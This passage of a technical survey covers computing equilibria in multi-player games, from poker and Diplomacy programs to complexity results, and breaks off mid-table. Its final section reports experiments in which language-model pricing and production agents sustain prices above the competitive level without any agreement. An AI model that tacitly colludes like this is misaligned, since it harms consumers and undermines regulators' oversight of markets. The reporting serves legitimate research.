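Equilibrium strategies can do well in practice. *Successful Nash Equilibrium Agent for a 3-Player Imperfect-Information Game* (2018) describes one that beat a variety of programs written for a class project on three-player Kuhn poker. But with three players, equilibrium strategies aren't guaranteed to do well. In an example from Abou Risk and Szafron, three players each put in one chip and secretly choose heads or tails. If two match, they split the third player's chip, and if all three match, everyone gets their chip back. Choosing at random is an equilibrium in which everyone breaks even on average. If two players switch to always choosing heads, a third who keeps choosing at random loses an average of half a chip per round.

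### When a game is nearly a sum of two-player games

MacQueen and Wright offer an explanation, based on polymatrix games, for why self-play works so well in poker. In a polymatrix game, each player plays a separate two-player game with each of the others, uses the same strategy in all of them, and adds up the payoffs. For example, a firm might charge one price while competing with each of its rivals for different customers.

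In a polymatrix game, each player's payoff is the sum of their payoffs from two-player games with each opponent. If the payoffs in each two-player game add up to zero or another constant, low regret leads to a Nash equilibrium, however many players there are. In other games with three or more players, the usual proof fails because the opponents' choices may be correlated. That correlation makes no difference in a polymatrix game, because each part of a player's payoff involves only one opponent. The players' total payoff is also constant, so, as with two players, the gains they could make by departing from their average strategies add up to their combined average regret. If each of n players has an average regret of at most ε, nobody can gain more than nε.

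This makes the average strategies an equilibrium, but it doesn't make them safe to use against unfamiliar opponents. MacQueen and Wright give an example with three players. Players 1 and 2 can each attack the other or attack player 0, who can defend or relax. A player who attacks player 0 is exposed to an attack from the remaining player. In one equilibrium, players 1 and 2 attack each other while player 0 relaxes. But if both attack player 0 instead, player 0 takes twice the damage of a single attack, even though it is still playing its equilibrium strategy.

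The problem is that the equilibrium of the whole game is not an equilibrium of each two-player game. If player 1 had only player 0 to think about, it would attack. MacQueen and Wright call a game subgame stable if this cannot happen by much. Let γ be the most that anybody could gain in any one of the two-player games when the whole game is in equilibrium. Let δ be the largest error in any player's payoff when one replaces the real game with a sum of constant-sum two-player games. Then a strategy learned through self-play can do worse against new opponents than it did in training by at most

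(n − 1)γ + 2δ,

as long as the new opponents choose their strategies independently. (Here γ also has to cover strategies that are only approximately in equilibrium.)

To test this on three-player Leduc poker, they trained strategies with CFR+, a faster variant of CFR, and looked for a sum of two-player games that matched the real payoffs whenever players used those strategies. On average δ was 0.009 and γ was 0.004, so the formula limits the loss to about 0.026 chips per hand, roughly two and a half times the largest loss they found. The test covers only opponents that had also learned with CFR+, and an unusual opponent could take the game outside the region where the approximation holds.

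They conjecture that Texas hold'em is similar, but the game is too large to check. The conjecture is plausible partly because most players soon fold, often leaving two players to compete for a fixed pot. When Abou Risk and Szafron had programs play three-player limit hold'em against copies of themselves, between 52% and 70% of hands were down to two players before any shared cards appeared.

Other games don't have this structure. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game, players see everyone's cards except their own and have to give each other hints. Self-trained programs develop private conventions for hinting and do badly with unfamiliar partners. MacQueen and Wright found much higher values of δ and γ in a toy version of Hanabi.

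The market-entry game is not close to a sum of constant-sum games either. An agent that enters alone earns 1, and a single rival lowers this to −1. In a polymatrix game, a second rival would lower it by about 2 again, to about −3, but here it stays at −1. The total payoff also varies, from 1 when one agent enters to −3 when all three do, so any constant-sum approximation must be wrong by at least 2/3 for some agent. With δ that large, the formula's bound on the loss is at least 4/3, which is a weak guarantee when payoffs only run from −1 to 1.

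### Which equilibrium?

The market-entry game is small enough to list all its equilibria, of which there are seven.

| Equilibria | Nobody enters | One enters | Two or three enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent always enters and the others stay out (three equilibria) | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Two agents each enter half the time and the third stays out (three equilibria) | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| All three enter 29.3% of the time (one equilibrium) | 35% | 44% | 21% |

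An analyst who computed all seven equilibria still could not tell from them whether a collision was impossible or had a one in four chance. Game theorists call this the equilibrium selection problem.

The agents face the same problem. Suppose each one computes the equilibria separately and picks its favourite, in which it alone enters. Each then plays its part correctly, so all three enter and lose 1. If each instead picks one of the three single-entrant equilibria at random, there is a 44% chance that exactly one enters, a 30% chance that nobody does, and a 26% chance of a collision, and none of the seven equilibria gives these probabilities.

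Brown and Sandholm use the Lemonade Stand Game to illustrate the problem. In this game, each player picks a point on a ring and tries to be as far as possible from the others. Any even spacing of the players is an equilibrium, and there are infinitely many of these. If each player independently chooses one of these arrangements and takes its own place in it, they are unlikely to end up evenly spaced.

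The problem occurs in poker too. Szafron, Gibson and Sturtevant (2013), in *A Parameterized Family of Equilibrium Profiles for Three-Player Kuhn Poker*, found a continuum of equilibria by studying solutions that CFR produced from different random starting points. In these equilibria, the second player can bluff with its two weakest cards anywhere from never to a quarter of the time. More frequent bluffing shifts up to 1/96 of a chip per hand from the first player to the third without changing the second player's own payoff, so the second player's aims don't determine how often it will bluff.

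Combining strategies from different equilibria can also hurt a player. Szafron and colleagues give a case in which the second player loses 1/32 of a chip per hand instead of 1/48, because the third player's strategy comes from a different equilibrium. These amounts are tiny, but the game is also very small. *Simplified three player Kuhn poker* (Billingham, 2017) finds three distinct equilibria in an even simpler game.

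Self-play does settle on a strategy, but which one may depend on chance events in training. MacQueen and Wright cite evidence that agents from separate training runs that differ only in their random numbers can do much worse together than with their own training partners. If a company trains its pricing agent by self-play, the agent might work well with copies of itself but badly with a competitor's agent trained the same way.

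### Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe. The map has 34 supply centres, and a player wins by holding 18 of them. Players write orders for their units in secret, and all the orders take effect at the same time. A unit can support another player's attack, so players do better if they cooperate, at least for a while. In the "no-press" version, players cannot talk, so they have to signal their intentions through their moves.

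Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained a program called DORA entirely by self-play. A player often has more than 10²⁰ possible sets of orders on a turn, so one neural network proposed a short list for each player and another estimated how good the resulting positions would be. DORA used regret matching to find an approximate equilibrium of the smaller game defined by these lists, chose its orders from that equilibrium, and trained both networks on the result.

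A short list can leave out the only good moves. In one position that Bakhtin and colleagues describe, just two of Austria's sets of orders would dislodge a crucial French unit, and a random choice would find one about once in a million tries. DORA therefore looked for more moves by changing the orders of neighbouring units in moves that were already good, and added to the list any that did better against the current equilibrium.

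They trained DORA on two versions of the game, with very different results. DORA became superhuman in a two-player variant that has only France and Austria but uses the same map and rules. The theory suggests this outcome, because an idealised form of the algorithm provably converges to an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games.

In the seven-player game, DORA's success depended on which programs it played against. A single program trained on human games did extremely badly against six copies of DORA, but a single copy of DORA did worse than the six human-trained programs it faced. Bakhtin and colleagues call this the first strong evidence that Diplomacy has multiple equilibria.

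Suppose seven people each have to choose one of two programs to play for them, DORA or a program trained on human games. If the other six have all chosen the same program, the seventh should choose it too. Everyone choosing DORA is therefore an equilibrium of this simplified game, and so is everyone choosing the human-trained program. Neither is necessarily an equilibrium of Diplomacy itself, where some third strategy might beat both. Even so, an analyst who studied only self-play would have predicted the wrong kind of behaviour among players who had learned from people.

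The remedy was to keep self-play close to human habits. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) presents Diplodocus, whose networks started out by imitating human games. During its search, each player maximises its expected payoff minus a penalty for departing from what a person would probably do. If h(a) is the probability that the imitation model gives to action a, and u(a) is the action's expected payoff, the player chooses a with probability proportional to

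h(a) · e^(u(a)/λ),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose people choose A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time, but B earns 0.1 more. With λ = 1, the player chooses B about 22% of the time, close to the human rate. With λ = 0.1, the share of B rises to 40%, and with λ = 0.01 to nearly 100%. Diplodocus used a range of λ values to account for opponents who follow human habits more or less closely.

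The imitation model also helps to select one of the market-entry game's seven equilibria, which the payoffs alone could not do. Suppose past records show that agent A enters 80% of the time and agents B and C each enter 10% of the time. If the others enter at those rates, entering is worth 0.62 to A and −0.64 to B or C. If λ is small, A will almost always enter and the others will almost always stay out.

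In a tournament of 200 games with 62 human participants, two versions of Diplodocus ranked first and third. Later in 2022, Meta's program Cicero used a related method in the full game, where players negotiate in writing. It used the other players' messages and the board to estimate what they would do. In 40 games in an anonymous online league, it scored more than twice the human players' average.

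Both programs needed a large record of human play. Without one, self-play had produced conventions that human players didn't share. An analyst studying a new market of AI agents might have no comparable record, and records of human trading would help only if the agents had picked up human habits.

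## Which games and which weaker kinds of equilibrium can be computed?

Without a record of past behaviour, an analyst has to rely on the rules of the market. Some rules give a game enough structure for a computer to find a Nash equilibrium, even with many agents. When the rules don't provide that structure, the analyst can look for a weaker kind of equilibrium instead.

### Networks of two-player games

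One such structure is the polymatrix game, a network of two-player games. In *Zero-sum Polymatrix Games*, Cai, Candogan and colleagues show that linear programming finds a Nash equilibrium in polynomial time if the agents' payoffs always add up to zero.

In their example, several evaders each choose an exit, and several inspectors each guard one of the exits in their own area. For each evader, one point goes either to the evader or to the inspector responsible for that exit. The points therefore always add up to the number of evaders, and subtracting that number from one player's payoff makes the game zero-sum. The same model could describe agents that each try to move stolen money through one of several payment channels while monitoring agents each audit one channel at a time.

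Let y be the agents' mixed strategies, and let pᵢ(s, y₋ᵢ) be what agent i earns from action s against the others. The linear program is

minimise Σᵢ wᵢ subject to wᵢ ≥ pᵢ(s, y₋ᵢ) for every agent i and action s.

The conditions are linear because each part of an agent's payoff involves only one opponent. Each wᵢ is at least what agent i could earn from a best response, and the agents' actual payoffs add up to zero, so the sum of the wᵢ cannot be negative. The sum is zero only if every agent is playing a best response. Nash's theorem guarantees that a solution with a sum of zero exists.

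The forecast can be less precise than in a two-player zero-sum game, because different equilibria can give an agent different payoffs. Suppose agent b plays matching pennies with a and c at once and must show them the same side. Agent a can only show heads and wins 1 from b if they match, while b wins 1 from c if they match. In one equilibrium, b shows tails and c shows heads, so a loses 1 and c wins 1. In another, b tosses a coin and c shows heads, so everyone breaks even on average.

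Some two-player games are also close enough to zero-sum to be easier to solve. Adding the two players' payoff tables gives a table whose rank (its number of linearly independent rows) measures how complicated the departure from zero-sum is. According to *Normal-Form Correlation in Markov Games* (Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026), a polynomial-time algorithm finds exact equilibria at rank 1. At any fixed rank, an ε-Nash equilibrium can be found in time polynomial in the size of the game and 1/ε, but finding a nearly exact one is already PPAD-complete at rank 3.

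### Congestion games

Agents that choose delivery routes or servers often care only about how many others choose the same ones. In a congestion game, each agent picks one or more resources, and its payoff from each resource depends on how many agents use it.

Each agent using a resource with k users incurs a cost c(k). The potential is the sum, over all resources, of c(1) + c(2) + ... + c(n), where n is the resource's current number of users. If an agent moves from a resource with k users to one with j users, its cost changes by c(j+1) − c(k), and so does the potential. Every switch that benefits an agent therefore lowers the potential, so agents who make such switches one at a time must eventually reach a pure equilibrium.

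The market-entry game is an example. With payoffs instead of costs, its potential is 0 if no agent enters, 1 if one enters, 0 if two do and −1 if all three do. Each profitable switch raises the potential, so these switches lead to a single entrant.

In large congestion games, players who improve their strategies one at a time can need exponentially many switches to reach a pure equilibrium. Finding a pure equilibrium is complete for PLS, the class of problems solvable by making small improvements until none is left. Finding an equilibrium of either kind, pure or mixed, is in both PLS and PPAD. *The Complexity of Gradient Descent* (2020) proved that the problems in both classes are exactly those in CLS (continuous local search). Babichenko and Rubinstein (2020) then showed in *Settling the complexity of Nash equilibrium in congestion games* that finding an equilibrium of either kind is CLS-complete.

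*The Complexity of Nash Equilibrium in Network Congestion and Coordination Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and Yan, 2026) proves that finding a Nash equilibrium in traffic networks is CLS-complete, even if the delay on each road is proportional to its traffic. Ordinary traffic networks are therefore not an easier case, unless every problem in CLS is easy. The paper proves the same result for polymatrix games in which each pair of neighbours shares the same payoff.

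Rough approximations are much easier here than in general games. Suppose costs never fall as users are added, and are scaled so that no agent's cost exceeds 1. The potential is then between 0 and n, where n is the number of agents. If agents switch only when doing so cuts their cost by more than ε, each switch lowers the potential by more than ε, so they stop after at most n/ε switches. For 69 agents and ε = 0.01, this is at most 6,900 switches, which a computer can simulate in moments.

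### Teams

Suppose a bank runs several fraud detectors against a single fraudster. The detectors share a payoff, which is the opposite of the fraudster's, but each chooses its action independently. Finding an equilibrium of such a game is CLS-complete, even with two detectors, according to *The Complexity of Symmetric Equilibria in Min-Max Optimization and Team Zero-Sum Games* (2025).

Adding a second fraudster makes finding an equilibrium to within ε as hard as it is in general games. In *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games*, Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2026) prove that the problem is PPAD-complete with two agents on each side, even if ε shrinks only polynomially as the game grows. They leave open whether it is hard for a fixed ε.

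When team members randomise independently, the minimax theorem does not apply because a team's payoff depends on products of its members' probabilities. If the members of each team share a stream of random numbers hidden from the other team, each team can randomise over combinations of actions as if it were one player. Linear programming can then solve the resulting two-player zero-sum game, although two agents with ten actions each become one player with 100 actions. Whether an analyst can compute an equilibrium can therefore depend on whether developers let agents share random numbers.

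### Crowds of interchangeable agents

In an anonymous game, an agent's payoff depends on its own action and on how many others choose each action, but not on which others choose it. Agents can still have different payoff functions. An anonymous game might describe a large market in which agents respond to total demand.

Anonymous games have short descriptions. With 69 agents and two actions, each agent's payoffs fit in a table of 138 numbers, one for each combination of the agent's own action and the number of other agents who enter (0 to 68). For a fixed number of actions and a fixed ε, algorithms can find an ε-Nash equilibrium in polynomial time. Liu (2026) surveys these algorithms in *The Complexity of Exact and Approximate Nash Equilibria in Anonymous Games*. The best ones take time polynomial in the number of agents and quasi-polynomial in 1/ε.

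Liu proves that the problem is PPAD-complete with only two actions if ε is exponentially small. With three actions, finding an exact equilibrium is FIXP-complete, so it is as hard as in general games with three or more players. The complexity of finding an exact equilibrium with two actions remains open.

The problem is hard because the number of agents who take an action can reveal which agents took it. Suppose three agents enter with probabilities 0.1, 0.001 and 0.00001. The chance that exactly two enter is about 0.0001, and when that happens it is almost always the first two. A payoff that depends on exactly two agents entering is then almost the same as one that depends on those two in particular. An anonymous game can imitate a circuit by combining many such payoffs. The incentives are tiny, so they matter only to someone who needs extreme precision. For ordinary forecasting, anonymous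 games are among the easiest many-player games to solve.

### How a tie-breaking rule can make a game hard

Advertising agents that divide a budget among several markets are playing a version of Colonel Blotto. In this game, each player distributes a fixed number of units among several battlefields, and whoever puts the most on a battlefield wins its value. A player can divide 20 units among 10 battlefields in about 10 million ways, but a polynomial-time algorithm can still find an equilibrium for two players who value the battlefields equally.

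Two papers from autumn 2026 study Colonel Blotto games with more players, who may value the same battlefield differently: Bichler and Ghosh's *The Complexity of Multiplayer Colonel Blotto Games with Player-Specific Values* and Pollatos and Kontogiannis's *The Complexity of Computing Nash Equilibria in Colonel Blotto Games*.

| What tied winners receive | Other conditions | Finding an equilibrium |
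|---|---|---|
| The full value each | Any budgets | Polynomial time |
| Equal shares | One unit per player | Polynomial time |
| Equal shares | Two units per player | Open |
| Equal shares | Three units per player, many players | PPAD-hard |
| Equal shares | Five players, larger budgets | PPAD-hard |
| Unequal shares | One unit per player | PPAD-hard |

In the two cases that can be solved in polynomial time, the algorithm finds an exact pure equilibrium. The hardness results apply to approximate equilibria, but with equal shares the result requires ε to shrink as the game grows.

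The tie-breaking rule changes the players' incentives, though a marketplace operator could easily regard it as a minor detail. If every tied winner gets the full value, a player never gains by outbidding a rival it can match. If two tied winners split the value, each has a reason to outbid the other, because bidding one more unit would double its share.

Computing an equilibrium can be hard even with two players if their payoffs are not constant-sum. Pollatos and Kontogiannis prove this for two battlefields on which a player's payoff rises with its own bid in at most three jumps. They also give an efficient approximation algorithm for games whose departure from constant-sum has a fixed rank.

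### What solvers manage in practice

Many games that arise in practice may be easier to solve than the worst case. *An Experimental Analysis of Lemke-Howson Algorithm* (Codenotti, De Rossi and Pagan, 2008) tested the Lemke–Howson algorithm, a path-following method for two-player games, on games with random payoffs. The algorithm's running time grew roughly as the seventh power of the game's size, but a modified version that recovers from a bad starting choice took only linear time.

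Support enumeration tries possible sets of actions for each player and solves for the probabilities. It works well on random games because they usually have equilibria in which each player uses few actions. Imre Bárány, Santosh Vempala and Adrian Vetta showed in 2007 that a large random two-player game very probably has an equilibrium in which each player uses only two.

But the probability that there is no such equilibrium shrinks only about as fast as 1/log N, where N is the number of actions. When there is none, the algorithm falls back on a method that may take exponential time, and these rare cases dominate the average running time. *Finding a Nash equilibrium of a random win-lose game* (2025) describes finding an algorithm with a polynomial average running time as a problem that had been open for 20 years. It gives such an algorithm for nearly all random games in which every payoff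 is 0 or 1.

Both methods are very slow on some games. *Unit Vector Games* (2015) constructs games in which one player has m actions and the other has 3m. If m is 100, the paper's formulas give about 4 billion steps for Lemke–Howson and 10⁵⁸ guesses for random support enumeration, ignoring constant factors.

Random games are usually easy to solve, but a hard game can remain hard after a little random noise is added to its payoffs, so its difficulty need not depend on numerical coincidences. *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (Xi Chen, Xiaotie Deng and Shang-Hua Teng, 2007) shows this. Suppose adding random noise of size σ to every payoff made any game solvable in time polynomial in N and 1/σ. An exact equilibrium of the noisy game is a 2σ-Nash equilibrium of the original, so setting σ = 1/(2N) would give a 1/N-Nash equilibrium of any game in polynomial time.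 But finding a 1/N-Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard.

With more players, exact solvers are still limited to small games. *Spatial Branch-and-Bound for Computing Multiplayer Nash Equilibrium*, by Černý, Das Gupta and Kroer (2025), uses the fact that in an equilibrium every action either has probability 0 or earns the player's best available payoff. Their solver measures the largest violation of this condition. It divides the space of strategies into regions and discards a region if a simpler, linear version of the problem shows that it contains no equilibrium. If the solver stops early, the remaining violation gives a limit on ε.

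They tested it on 96 games with up to six players and six actions each. It solved all of them, while the two rival exact methods each solved about a fifth within an hour. They chose these games because, in most of the other kinds they considered from a standard collection, a simple search over pure strategies found an equilibrium or something close to one within two seconds.

*Sample-based Approximation of Nash in Large Many-Player Games via Gradient Descent* (Gemp, 2021) describes a method for larger games that samples payoffs instead of storing the whole table. It handled a game with seven players and 21 actions each, which has 1.8 billion outcomes. The method begins with players who choose almost at random and gradually makes them more likely to choose better actions. In almost all games, this path leads to a single equilibrium, so the method offers a way to select one from many, although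 it is not guaranteed to converge. Real agents need not select the same equilibrium.

### Correlated equilibrium as a linear program

In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator can coordinate the agents' choices, so the choices don't have to be independent. This removes the products of probabilities that make Nash equilibria hard to find.

In the market-entry game with agents A, B and C, let q(A) be the probability that only A enters, q(AB) the probability that only A and B enter, and q(∅) the probability that nobody does. If A is told to enter, staying out would earn it 0, so it obeys if

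q(A) − q(AB) − q(AC) − q(ABC) ≥ 0.

If A is told to stay out, it obeys if entering would not earn more than 0:

q(∅) − q(B) − q(C) − q(BC) ≤ 0.

B and C have two conditions each as well. The eight probabilities must also be non-negative and add up to 1. All these conditions are linear, so linear programming can find the highest or lowest value of any quantity that is linear in the probabilities. For example, the total payoff is

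q(A) + q(B) + q(C) − 2[q(AB) + q(AC) + q(BC)] − 3q(ABC).

Its highest value is 1, when exactly one agent always enters, and its lowest is 0. The ranges for the outcomes are as follows.

| Outcome | Lowest probability | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters | 0% | 40% |
| Exactly one agent enters | 43% | 100% |
| Two or three agents enter | 0% | 33% |

Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, so all seven Nash equilibria of this game lie within these ranges. An analyst can therefore say that collisions will happen at most a third of the time in any equilibrium of either kind, without choosing among them. Finding the highest possible total payoff is NP-hard for Nash equilibria but takes polynomial time for correlated equilibria of a game given as a table.

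Coarse correlated equilibria are at least as easy to compute, because they require only that no agent gains by committing in advance to one action. In this game they are the same as correlated equilibria, because each agent has only two actions. Committing to enter changes what an agent does only when the recommendation would have been to stay out, and entering is the only way to disobey that recommendation.

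### When the outcomes are too many to list

For 69 agents with two actions each, this linear program would have 2⁶⁹ unknowns but only 138 conditions about obeying recommendations. In 2008, Christos Papadimitriou and Tim Roughgarden found a method that takes advantage of the small number of conditions, and they called it "ellipsoid against hope".

Their method uses the dual program, in which unknowns and conditions exchange roles. They set it up to have a solution only if the game has no correlated equilibrium. Every game has a correlated equilibrium, so the dual program has no solution. The algorithm searches for a solution anyway, and for each candidate it finds a set of independent strategies that rules the candidate out. After polynomially many attempts, these sets are enough to prove that there is no solution. Some mixture of them must then be a correlated equilibrium, and a small linear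 program finds the weights.

Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026) explain the method's two requirements in *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria*. A computer must be able to calculate expected payoffs efficiently when agents randomise independently, and each agent must have a manageable number of complete strategies. An agent that moves several times or chooses a route through a network usually has far too many.

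A large number of strategies is much less of an obstacle to computing coarse correlated equilibria. An analyst can simulate learning agents and record their joint play, which approximates a coarse correlated equilibrium when every agent has low regret. Efficient learning rules that achieve low regret exist for many games with enormous numbers of strategies.

### When to reveal the recommendations

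If agents move more than once, the kind of correlated equilibrium depends on when the mediator tells them what to do. In an extensive-form correlated equilibrium, an agent receives each recommendation only when it reaches the decision it applies to. In a normal-form correlated equilibrium, an agent receives its whole plan before the game begins, so it can use the recommendations for later moves to decide whether to follow the earlier ones.

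*Normal-Form Correlation in Markov Games* gives an example that can be adapted to Alice and Bob, who each earn 2 for a meal together at their own favourite restaurant and 1 at the other's. Suppose Alice can also stay at home for a payoff of 1.25. A mediator tells her to go out and tosses a coin to choose the restaurant. If she learns the result only after leaving home, she goes, because going out is worth 1.5 on average. If she sees the whole plan in advance, she stays at home whenever the coin picks Bob's restaurant. The plan therefore works only if the recommendations arrive one at a time.

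A polynomial-time algorithm finds an extensive-form correlated equilibrium of a game tree with perfect recall. No such algorithm was known for finding a normal-form correlated equilibrium, and the problem's complexity was a long-standing open question until Cheval and colleagues placed it in PPAD in November 2026, which means it is no harder than finding a Nash equilibrium. Their method reduces an extremely accurate approximate Nash equilibrium to a short list of combinations of plans, then uses a linear program to adjust the probabilities and make the correlated equilibrium exact.

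This does not show that the problem is hard, so a polynomial-time algorithm might still exist. Cheval and colleagues prove that the problem is PPAD-complete only when the answer may use at most a specified number of combinations, roughly the square of the game's size.

Hardness is better established for a wider class, polytope games, in which each strategy is a point in a shape defined by linear inequalities, such as the possible divisions of a budget. *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* proves that finding a correlated equilibrium of these games with exponentially small error is PPAD-hard if the answer must be a list of polynomial length. For errors that shrink only polynomially, the result also depends on the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture.

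Learning a correlated equilibrium can also be hard. To approach one, agents need low swap regret, meaning they could not have earned much more by replacing each strategy with another whenever they used it. *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) proves that in some settings with large strategy spaces, no learning rule can guarantee low swap regret without exponentially many rounds. Agents in such settings may reach only a coarse correlated equilibrium.

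*Normal-Form Correlation in Markov Games* gives an algorithm for a few agents that can all see the current state of a changing situation, such as vehicles that receive complete routing plans before they leave. For a fixed number of agents, it approximates a normal-form correlated equilibrium in time polynomial in the size of the game and 1/ε. The exponent grows with the number of agents, so the method does not suit a large market.

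Finding one equilibrium doesn't show how much the others differ from it. No polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether a game tree has a normal-form correlated equilibrium with a total payoff above a given amount, because the problem is EXPTIME-hard. The same problem is NP-complete for several other kinds of correlated equilibrium. The ranges that were easy to calculate for the market-entry game can therefore be infeasible to calculate when agents move several times.

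### Bounding total welfare without finding an equilibrium

We can prove a claim about every equilibrium without finding any of them. For example, Roughgarden's smoothness argument limits how bad the total outcome can be in every coarse correlated equilibrium.

Suppose the delay on each road in a network is proportional to the number of vehicles using it. Let C be the expected total delay in some coarse correlated equilibrium, and C* the total delay under the best possible plan. In the equilibrium, no vehicle can lower its expected delay by switching alone to its route in the best plan, so C is at most the sum of the delays each vehicle would expect if it alone switched.

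Suppose a road has k users in actual play and m under the best plan. Each of those m vehicles would share it with at most k others, so together they would expect delays of at most m(k+1), times the road's delay per user. For any whole numbers m and k,

m(k+1) ≤ (5/3)m² + (1/3)k².

The total delay on the road is proportional to m² under the best plan and to k² in actual play. Adding up over all roads and averaging over play gives

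C ≤ (5/3)C* + (1/3)C,

and therefore C ≤ 2.5C*. The total delay can never be more than two and a half times the minimum. If n vehicles are still learning and each has an average regret of at most ε, the limit rises by only 1.5nε.

Finding a Nash equilibrium in these networks is CLS-complete, but the bound holds for all their equilibria and for any learning rule with low regret. The bound guarantees a range rather than giving a precise forecast, so if the average journey takes 20 minutes under the best plan, it allows an average of anything from 20 to 50 minutes.

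In other games, the equilibria vary too much to give a useful bound on the total payoff. The best total payoff in the market-entry game is 1, but some correlated equilibria have a total of 0, so a correlated equilibrium does not guarantee any positive fraction of the best total.

Prices can be similarly hard to predict. *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* notes that sellers can have vanishing regret and still collude, so a regulator cannot rule out collusion by checking that pricing agents have low regret. Low swap regret is a stricter requirement and can help limit prices above the competitive level.

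## Do language-model agents behave as Nash equilibrium predicts?

In experiments, language-model agents often reach the Nash equilibrium of a single round when prompted to consider only that round. When they play the same game repeatedly, they usually charge more, produce less or contribute more than they would in that equilibrium. Some of this behaviour may be an equilibrium of the repeated game, some depends on the wording of prompts, and some fits no equilibrium.

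### Holding back output

*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) tested agents running on Google's Gemini Pro in two games. In the first, each agent bids for network capacity, pays its bid, and receives a share of the capacity in proportion to its bid. If two agents each value the whole capacity at 2, both bid 0.5 in the Nash equilibrium, and each gets half the capacity and a payoff of 0.5. If both bid 0.1 instead, each still gets half, but its payoff rises to 0.9.

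The second game is Cournot competition, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. In one version, each of two firms earns x(15 − X), where x is its own output and X is the total. In the Nash equilibrium, each firm produces 5 and earns 25. If both produced 3.75, they would earn about 28.1 each.

The agents' behaviour depended on the prompt. They settled at the Nash equilibrium when told to maximise only their current-round payoff. When told to maximise their total over all rounds, they changed their actions slowly, and the result depended on their random first moves. Agents could also learn to cooperate. In one Cournot game, both firms started with an output of 5, one cut to 4 in round 2, and both were producing 3.75 by round 5. Cooperation weakened near the end, and in the final round the agent played its best response.

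Yao and colleagues conclude that agents tend to cooperate when they look several rounds ahead and know that the game is not zero-sum. However, the cooperative prompt they quote, for the bidding game, states that everybody gains if all bids fall together. It also includes advice to bid well below the Nash equilibrium, match an opponent who bids low and punish one who doesn't. Agents that follow this advice reveal little about what they would do without it. When agents in a group could see only the total of everyone's actions, they did not cooperate and behaved somewhat erratically, although they needed only that total to calculate their own payoffs.

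*Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (Deshpande and Jacobson, 2026) found that agents restrict output even without such advice. The agents ran firms, choosing how much to produce and how much to invest in cutting costs. The prompt told each agent to explore strategies and maximize profit. The agents saw past prices and total output, but not the formulas behind them. The main experiments ran between August 2024 and March 2025 and used GPT-4, which is now an old model.

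Three markets of five firms ran for 300 rounds each. Over the last 50 rounds, prices averaged 12% to 32% above the Nash equilibrium price. The four larger firms produced less than their equilibrium output, while the smallest produced more and earned over twice its equilibrium profit. In markets with two firms, average prices ranged from 10% to more than 80% above equilibrium.

Poor arithmetic is an unlikely explanation, because investment stayed fairly close to its equilibrium level. GPT-4 also found the Nash equilibrium in all three runs against a program that always played it, and in all three against one that played a best response to the previous round. When best-response programs replaced the agents running the two largest of the five firms, prices fell almost to the Nash level. The replacement did not change the game's payoffs or its one-round equilibrium, so to predict the prices an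 analyst would also have needed to know what kind of opponents the agents faced.

### Cooperation as an equilibrium of the repeated game

Producing less than the one-round equilibrium can be rational. Suppose the two firms in Yao and colleagues' Cournot game can produce only 3.75 or 5. A firm's profit in each round is as follows.

| | Other firm produces 3.75 | Other firm produces 5 |
|---|---|---|
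| Firm produces 3.75 | 28.1 | 23.4 |
| Firm produces 5 | 31.3 | 25.0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each firm earns more by producing 5, whatever the other does, but both earn less if they each produce 5 than if they each produce 3.75. In a single round, the only Nash equilibrium is for both to produce 5.

Now suppose that after every round there is a probability δ of another. Both firms produce 3.75 as long as both have always done so, and otherwise produce 5 forever. A firm that breaks this arrangement gains about 3.1 in that round, because it earns 31.3 instead of 28.1. It then loses about 3.1 in every later round, because it earns 25 instead of 28.1. The expected number of later rounds is

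δ + δ² + δ³ + … = δ/(1−δ),

which is at least 1 if δ is at least ½. If another round is at least as likely as not, neither firm can gain by breaking the arrangement, so cooperation is a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. (If the firms can choose any output, the best way to cheat is to produce 5.625, and δ must be at least 0.53.)

Always producing 5 is also an equilibrium. If the firms are patient enough, cooperating only in every other round is another, and it earns each of them about 26.6 on average. The folk theorem generalises this. If players are patient enough and can observe one another's actions, any feasible average payoffs can arise in a Nash equilibrium of the infinitely repeated game, as long as each player gets more than the payoff the others could hold them down to.

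A departure from the one-round equilibrium therefore does not by itself refute equilibrium reasoning. But the folk theorem allows so many outcomes that this reasoning becomes much less useful for prediction. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) write in *How language model agents reshape price competition* that repeated-game theory describes which outcomes agents can sustain but does not predict which one they will reach.

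If both firms know which round is the last, both should produce 5 in that round, since there is no later cooperation to protect. They then have nothing to lose by producing 5 in the round before, and the same reasoning extends back to the first round. Yao and colleagues' agents knew how many rounds there were, so by this logic they should not have cooperated at all. However, David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson showed in 1982 that if each player sees a small chance that the other is committed to returning cooperation for cooperation, both may do best to cooperate until shortly before the end, which is roughly what the agents did.

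### Pricing agents

Regulators worry about repeated play mainly because pricing software might keep prices high without any agreement between its owners. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) reviews the earlier evidence. In German local markets with two petrol stations, profit margins rose after both stations adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. In a 2024 experiment by Sara Fish and colleagues, GPT-4 agents given a plain instruction to maximise long-run profit quickly reached prices above the competitive level.

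Lee extended that experiment to four firms selling similar but not identical products. Each agent saw the last 20 rounds of prices but did not know how many rounds the game would last. The agents could not communicate. The cost per unit was 1, the one-round Nash price was 1.33, and the price that maximised the firms' joint profit was 2.05. Lee ran 20 markets of 200 rounds for each combination of models, using providers' cheapest models with reasoning off or at its lowest setting. When one model ran all four firms, the results for the last 50 rounds were as follows.

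| Model | Average price | Share of possible gain over Nash profit |
|---|---|---|
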